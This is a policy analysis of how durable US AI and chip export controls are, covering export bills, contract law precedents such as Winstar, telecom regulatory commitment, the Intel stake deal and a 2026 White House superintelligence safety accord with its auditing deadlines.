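The arms-sales process has still influenced presidents, mostly before the formal review period begins. By custom, the State Department tells the relevant committees about a sale early, and a committee's chairman or senior opposition member can delay it by objecting, which gives the department a reason to negotiate. But the custom has no legal force, and the arms-sales law lets a president skip the review by declaring an emergency, as Trump's first administration did in 2019 for about $8 billion of sales. Banks's bill has no emergency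 exception, so its notice requirement would be harder to avoid.

Under a ban, a president who wants to sell Blackwell chips to China has to persuade Congress to change the law. A review instead leaves it to opponents to stop an H200 sale by winning two-thirds votes in both chambers within a month.

Even the ban would depend on enforcement. The bill would insert it into the part of ECRA that excludes ordinary judicial review, so a competitor or a state would struggle to challenge a licence that BIS had issued illegally. A president could also suspend the ban, as Trump suspended the TikTok law. Nvidia would then have to decide whether a letter from the attorney general was enough protection for shipments worth billions of dollars.

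### Where the chip bills stood on 5 December 2026

Supporters again tried to pass the bill as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defence bill by 18 votes to 9 (Forkast). By mid-October the full House had passed a defence bill but the full Senate had not (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

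Senator Jim Banks proposed the ban in April with no end date, but Senate negotiators softened it. In July, his office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) said the new version would extend Trump's existing policy of not selling the most advanced chips to China for 18 months. If Trump signed that version in December 2026, the ban could end in June 2028, about seven months before his term does. He could then approve Blackwell sales without asking Congress to repeal the ban.

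For less advanced chips, the July version would require Commerce to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users, or give unauthorised parties remote access. It would also prohibit blanket approvals.

Two other bills were moving with it. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A text published by the House Rules Committee starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms, which would give Commerce considerable influence over how strict the requirement became. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China by companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching controls. Negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement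 for American permission, so a future administration could allow the work to continue.

On 3 December, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), described this as the first time Scott had signalled his support. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker who had to approve the bills, and that the agreed package also covers Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad and gives Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. On 5 December the bills were not yet law, and negotiators still had to publish the final defence bill.

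| Measure | What it would command | What it would leave to the president |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act (dropped in 2025) | Deny a licence if American buyers do not come first | Approve or refuse any certified sale |
| AI Overwatch Act, April 2026 | Ban Blackwell-class sales with no end date | License H200-class chips, and later propose new thresholds |
| AI Overwatch Act, defence-bill version | Ban Blackwell-class sales for 18 months | License H200-class chips, and let the ban lapse |
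| Chip Security Act | Require tracking or monitoring of exported chips | Much of the choice of method |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales of chip-making machines | Permit servicing in China |

The politics had changed since Nvidia and the White House defeated GAIN AI. Jensen Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated as chief executive eleven days after he resigned, appeared before committees in both chambers that week because of the scandal over him. He acknowledged to senators that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked Huang, "now you're saying you're for it?"

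Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expected Trump to sign a defence bill that contained the measures because he wants its military spending, including money for the war with Iran. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, saw up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Both spoke to Marketplace for *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Trump vetoed a defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him within ten days. The bill's wide support makes it a good place for a chip control, but also gives negotiators a reason to weaken any provision that might delay the rest.

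### Federal bills on frontier safety

Congress was further from putting duties on AI developers. In September 2026, Bullis counted dozens of bills in both chambers to regulate the industry or help it grow (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

Obernolte and Trahan's 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The draft would write some existing government programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A president would find those programmes harder to close than ones that exist only by executive order.

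Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Accepting the draft meant giving up existing state laws in return for federal duties that a later Congress might weaken or an administration might not enforce.

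The Senate's September draft went further and would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block the release of unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). These two parts would probably not be equally durable. Like the export powers in ECRA, a power to block releases is useful only if officials choose to use it. A duty of care applies to companies directly, and it could still matter under an unwilling president if the final law let states or injured people enforce it in court.

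### Do statutes age badly?

The best argument against putting technical controls into a statute is that Congress acts slowly and AI changes quickly. A fixed threshold can become too strict as ordinary products improve, or too lax as developers find ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. SB 53's threshold has both problems, as Biden's did.

In 1997 Congress used a defence bill to control exports of high-performance computers to countries including China and Russia. Exporters had to notify the government before they sold a computer that could perform more than 2,000 million theoretical operations a second. The president had to give Congress 180 days' notice before raising the limit. By 1999 Apple was advertising a desktop computer as so powerful that the government classed it as a weapon. Congress cut the notice period to 60 days in 2000, and by early 2002 presidents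 had raised the limit to 190,000 million operations, 95 times the original figure.

Those adjustments kept the law from covering every office computer, and Congress could see each change before it took effect. But the 180-day wait was long in a market where computers improved every few months. The case favors adjustable thresholds with a short notice period over fixed ones.

An adjustable threshold also gives some power back to the officials whom Congress wanted to restrain. If BIS could raise the Overwatch Act's limit for restricted chips from 21,000 to 40,000 TPP, it could legalise sales of the B200 without changing the ban. The bill's 24-month lock, national-security test and vote among departments would slow such a change. A stronger safeguard would let officials tighten the threshold alone but require a new vote in Congress to loosen it. That would be safer for a control on China than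 for a domestic safety law, where a threshold that officials could only tighten might eventually cover small companies that pose little risk. SB 53 reduces that danger by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues. It also directs a state agency to recommend updated definitions every year, which the legislature can adopt or ignore.

A sunset clause is another answer. It makes Congress reconsider a law that may no longer fit the technology, and it can win votes from members who would refuse a permanent rule. An eighteen-month sunset would be shorter than both the time between some generations of chips and the rest of Trump's term, so the ban on Blackwell sales could end before anyone knew how well it had worked. A five-year sunset would carry the ban into the next presidency and still force a review. Congress could also make the ban permanent and put an expiry date only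 on its technical definitions, with the old definitions applying until it agreed on new ones.

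## Whether contracts and negotiated commitments last longer

Officials can also commit the government by signing a contract. The next president inherits the contract because the United States is the party to it. If the government breaks it, the other party can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Treasury can pay an award from a standing fund without a new vote in Congress. The argument for using contracts as controls is that they can make it cost the government money to reverse a policy. The government owed no damages when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, but it might have owed some if the revocation had broken a contract.

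How far this restrains a government depends on the size of the bill and on whether anyone has a reason to send it.

### The savings banks that won damages from Congress's change of law

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which grew out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Hundreds of savings banks, known as thrifts, were failing, and the federal deposit insurer did not have enough money to close them all. Regulators persuaded healthier thrifts and outside investors to take over the failing ones. In return, the regulators let the buyers count an intangible asset called supervisory goodwill towards the capital reserves every thrift had to hold.

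Suppose a failing thrift owed its depositors $500 million and had assets worth $450 million. A buyer who took it over without paying anything could record the missing $50 million as goodwill. If the thrift had to hold reserves of 3 percent, or about $15 million, the goodwill more than covered that. Without the goodwill, the thrift had no reserves and its debts exceeded its assets.

In 1989 Congress barred thrifts from counting goodwill this way. Regulators then seized two of the three thrifts in the case, while the third, Glendale Federal, survived by raising private money. All three sued, and seven of the nine justices agreed that the government owed them damages. Justice David Souter, in the main opinion, treated the agreements as a kind of insurance. Congress could still change the rules for thrifts, but the government had accepted the risk of such a change and had to pay for the resulting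 losses.

Courts award money in these cases and do not order Congress to restore a law, so the thrifts did not get their old accounting rules back. An appeals court upheld an award of about $381 million to Glendale only in 2004, fifteen years after Congress changed the rules. A president who breaks a contract to end an AI control could be long out of office before the government has to pay.

### Two defences for the government

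The government had argued that it cannot give up its power to make law unless a contract says so in unmistakable terms. Without this rule, an ordinary supply contract might prevent Congress from changing taxes or safety standards. In 1986, for example, the Supreme Court let Congress stop states from withdrawing their employees from Social Security, even though California's agreement with the government had allowed the state to withdraw.

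Souter thought the rule did not apply in *Winstar*, because paying damages would not stop Congress from regulating thrifts. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for three justices, thought that it applied but that the regulators' promise was clear enough to satisfy it. No majority agreed on when a promise must be unmistakable. A company that wants protection from a future AI law would therefore be wise to ask for a clause saying that the government will pay if the law changes.

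The government also raised the sovereign acts defence, under which it does not owe damages as a contracting party for "public and general" acts it performs as a lawmaker. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a merchant bought silk from the government, but a federal embargo on rail shipments delayed delivery while the price of silk fell. He recovered nothing because the embargo applied to everyone.

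Souter and two other justices thought the 1989 law was different because Congress had passed it partly to escape the agreements with the thrifts. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor did not join that part of his opinion, but all four agreed that the government could not use a change in the law as an excuse after accepting the risk of that change. In a later thrift case, the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears these claims, upheld damages because Congress had breached an implied duty of good faith by taking away benefits.

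For AI, the defence would be easier to use after a broad rule than after an order to one company, such as Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, because a broad rule looks public and general. The AI Diffusion Rule, for example, covered every exporter of advanced chips.

### What the government pays when it ends a contract early

The government can end most federal purchasing contracts much more cheaply. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs much of what agencies buy, requires them to include a termination for convenience clause. The clause lets an official end all or part of the work whenever that is in the government's interest.

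Courts interpret that interest very broadly. The Congressional Research Service's *Terminating Contracts for the Government’s Convenience* lists accepted reasons that include a supplier's refusal to change the contract, a poor working relationship and a wish to avoid a dispute with Congress. Courts have also allowed termination when the contract had no clause permitting it. After the Civil War, the Navy suspended contracts for equipment it no longer needed, and the Supreme Court refused to award the supplier its expected profits. An agency risks a claim for breach only in unusual cases, such as when it signed without intending to keep its promises.

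Suppose an agency hires a company to test ten AI models for $1 million each. The company expects each test to cost $800,000, so it would earn $2 million on the whole contract. The agency accepts four tests and then ends the contract. By that time, the company has also spent $1 million preparing for the other six. If the two sides cannot agree on a settlement, the official applies the formula in FAR's *Termination for Convenience of the Government (Fixed-Price)* (2012):

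| Item | Payment |
|---|---|
| Four accepted tests at the contract price | $4.0 million |
| Costs already incurred on the other six | $1.0 million |
| Profit on those costs, if the official allows 10 percent | $0.1 million |
| Settlements with subcontractors | $0.2 million |
| Legal and accounting costs of the settlement | $0.1 million |
| Total | $5.4 million |

The company has spent $4.5 million, including $3.2 million on the four finished tests, so it keeps a profit of $0.9 million and loses the other $1.1 million it had expected. The FAR rules out anticipated profits and consequential damages, so the company gets nothing for customers it turned away to make room for this work. If it had been heading for a loss on the whole contract, the official would allow no profit on the unfinished work and reduce the settlement further.

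Ending the contract early costs the agency $1.4 million on top of the price of the tests it received, but saves the $6 million it would have paid for the rest. This would hardly deter an administration that wanted to stop testing AI models.

### Telephone licences in five countries

Economists have studied a similar problem in telecommunications. *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment* (Levy and Spiller, 1994) compares privatised telephone companies in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom to find out what stops a government from changing the rules after a company has built its network.

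Spiller and Tommasi (2004), in *The Institutions of Regulation*, explain why governments are tempted to cut a company's revenue after it has invested. Suppose a cable network costs $100 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and investors need revenue of $20 million a year to earn a fair return. Once the network is built, the government can hold revenue down to $12 million. The company will keep operating, because this covers its running costs and it could sell the buried cables for very little. It will not build another network, but the effects of that may appear only after the next election, and most voters enjoy lower bills in the meantime.

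American governments have done this too. Spiller (2011) describes in *Transaction Cost Regulation* how San Francisco raised its monthly payment to a water company from $2.50 to $5 per fire hydrant in return for the company's investment in larger pipes. After the company had invested, the city cut the payment to $1.75.

Levy and Spiller found that many kinds of regulation could attract investment as long as something restrained officials from making arbitrary decisions. Whether a contract or a statute restrained them better depended on the country's political system. A British government with a majority in Parliament can change a statute quickly but has to respect independent courts, so Britain put its price rules in British Telecom's licence, which the regulator could not simply rewrite. Spiller and Vogelsang concluded that the licence had a strong stabilising effect, partly because several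 agencies had to check any amendment. In Chile, where a president's opponents often had enough seats in Congress to block a new law, a detailed statute gave investors similar protection.

Securing a commitment by contract could be expensive. Jamaica's licence promised the telephone company a return of 17.5 to 20 percent on its shareholders' capital and left regulators little discretion. Service improved, but Spiller and Sampson, in *Regulation, institutions and commitment*, report widespread criticism of the tight monopoly that the licence produced. They still regard the arrangement as a practical response to Jamaica's weak institutions.

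A licence protected a company much less if the government was willing to ignore it. Argentina broke its promise to link telephone prices to inflation soon after privatisation, though the companies stayed profitable because the government had raised prices so much beforehand. The American company Azurix paid almost $440 million in 1999 for a water concession in the province of Buenos Aires. It gave up the concession about two years later, complaining that the province had not allowed the promised price increases. In 2006 an international tribunal awarded Azurix about $165 million.

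The comparison covers only five countries and applies only partly to American AI policy. A federal statute is already hard to repeal, so the United States resembles Chile more than Britain. A contract therefore adds less to a statute than it would in Britain. A contract could add more to an executive order or an export rule, which the executive branch can change without Congress. Chip factories resemble telephone networks because their owners can't move them once they have spent the money.

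The greatest difference is who wants the promise kept. Telephone companies and thrifts sued because the government had broken its promises to them. With AI controls, the developer usually makes the promise, for example to let officials test a model. A government that dislikes the control can release the developer from it, and the developer will probably be glad to agree. Because this breaks no contract, no one can claim damages.

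Outsiders who benefit from such a promise usually can't enforce it either. Drug manufacturers sign contracts with the federal government that cap the prices they charge certain clinics and hospitals that serve poor patients. Santa Clara County in California, which ran some of these facilities, sued several manufacturers for overcharging them. In *Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled that the county could not sue under the contracts, because the contracts only repeated duties in a statute that Congress had left the government to enforce. An AI contract could expressly give outsiders a right to sue, but few developers would sign it without getting something valuable in return.

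### The testing agreements of August 2024

On 29 August 2024 the AI Safety Institute announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had each signed a memorandum of understanding with it. The agreements set out how the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, and provided for joint research on how to measure and reduce the models' risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart.

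The institute did not publish the full texts with the announcement. The announcement mentioned neither a penalty for a company that withheld a model nor a power to delay a release. Within four months, the institute and its British counterpart had published results from joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

The institute had presented the agreements as building on Executive Order 14110, but cooperation continued after Trump revoked the order less than five months later. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, he kept voluntary agreements with developers as one of its tasks and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on foreign AI systems. That summer, CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. The flaws could have let an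 attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Google, Microsoft and xAI later also agreed to testing.

These agreements outlasted the order, the institute's name and the administration that signed them, probably because both sides benefited. Government testers can draw on classified weapons knowledge that companies lack, and the companies get expert testing and some political goodwill. But neither side seems to have wanted to leave, so we can learn little from the agreements' survival about whether they would bind a reluctant developer or a hostile president.

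Outsiders know even less about the voluntary reviews under Trump's June 2026 order. Three months after he signed it, policy advocates were still asking him to release the framework for those reviews (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

Intel's contract with the Commerce Department shows what can happen when a new administration does want different terms. In November 2024 the department awarded Intel up to $7.86 billion under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The department would pay in instalments as Intel met milestones for its factories, and had paid $2.2 billion by August 2025.

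On 7 August 2025 Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his links to Chinese companies. Tan met Trump four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9 percent stake, mostly in exchange for grants it had already been awarded.

The government would receive 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each, about $8.9 billion in total. It would pay with the remaining $5.7 billion of the CHIPS award and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military. The shares closed at $24.80 that day, so the stake was worth about $10.7 billion, $1.9 billion more than the agreed price.

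| | Award of November 2024 | Agreement of August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government gets | Progress on factories, and a share of unexpectedly high profits | Shares in Intel |
| When Intel receives the CHIPS money | As it meets milestones | The remaining $5.7 billion almost immediately |
| Government's right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion | Yes, under certain conditions | No |
| Limits on share buybacks and expansion in some countries | Yes | Partly kept |

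The threat of damages did little to stop the government from asking Intel for new terms. Intel could have sued under its contract, but a lawsuit would have taken years, and Intel needed the money, new customers and the government's goodwill much sooner. Commerce could also have disputed whether Intel had met each milestone.

The administration could reasonably argue that taxpayers now owned part of a company they would otherwise have subsidised for nothing in return. By the end of 2025, Intel's share price was well above the $20.47 the government had paid, so the government had made a large profit on paper.

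However, the original contract lasted only nine months as a means of control. The government had relied mainly on the milestones to make sure that Intel built the factories, but the two parties agreed to remove those milestones. Nobody else could challenge this in court, for the same reason that Santa Clara County could not sue the drug manufacturers.

The new agreement gives Intel a different incentive to keep its factories. For five years, the government can buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share if Intel's ownership of its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, so selling the factories could be costly for Intel's other shareholders. A later administration could waive this right too, but it would be giving up something of obvious financial value, whereas waiving a construction milestone has no cost that appears in the Treasury's accounts.

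### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted the contract to bar the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reported that Anthropic resisted pressure to remove these protections.

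The Pentagon could have ended the contract for convenience and bought models elsewhere. Instead it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Judge Rita Lin later found unlawful. Her ruling protected Anthropic from punishment, but a supplier has no general right to make the government keep buying. The Pentagon also had alternatives, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A supplier's terms can restrain the military only while the military needs that supplier or competitors insist on similar terms.

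### The Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

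- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

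The accord covers hiring an auditor and involving company boards, which Biden's Executive Order 14110 left to the companies. The order did require developers to report the results of safety tests, but the accord gives the government no regular reports on what the companies find.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with Trump's AI task force in early December, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported:

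| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team |
| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Make public a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene the independent board committee to review compliance |

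The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company is keeping its commitments, but most of them are for preparatory steps. A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

#### Can anyone enforce it?

The accord sets out no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The government would also struggle to sue for breach of contract, because a court would look for an exchange of promises and an intention to be legally bound. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

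Officials can also apply pressure by withholding government business or threatening export restrictions. Commerce, for example, kept the right to restrict Anthropic's models again if the company broke its undertakings of June 2026. Such enforcement depends entirely on the administration's willingness to act, so a president who lost interest in the accord could stop enforcing it without revoking it.

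The Federal Trade Commission could act against a company that deceived its customers, for instance by advertising an audit that never took place. Such a case would punish the false claim about the accord rather than a failure to carry it out. Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Investors could also sue a listed company that misled them about its safety controls, and such suits will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public.

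California law may offer the most practical way to enforce the accord. If a developer includes its commitments on auditors and board oversight in the risk plan that SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, the state's attorney general can seek penalties when the developer breaks them. The accord's legal force would then depend on a state law that Trump has tried to override. A developer could avoid enforcement by describing its commitments vaguely or leaving them out of the plan, and it could change the plan later if it published its reasons.

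#### An earlier set of promises

Five of the six signatories had already made voluntary commitments to Biden in 2023, including internal and external testing of models before release. Those commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues. Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) later scored 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched their promises. The companies averaged a little over half of the available points and did especially badly on protecting model weights. The scores reflect only what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than their scores suggest. But the results give little reason to expect all six companies to carry out the new accord equally well without outside pressure.

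The accord's supporters disagree about what should follow it. David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The text allows for later laws or regulations but does not commit anyone to support them. If the audits work, they could give Congress a tested model for a statute. They could also weaken the case for one, because companies could argue that they already do what it would require, although they would remain free to stop.
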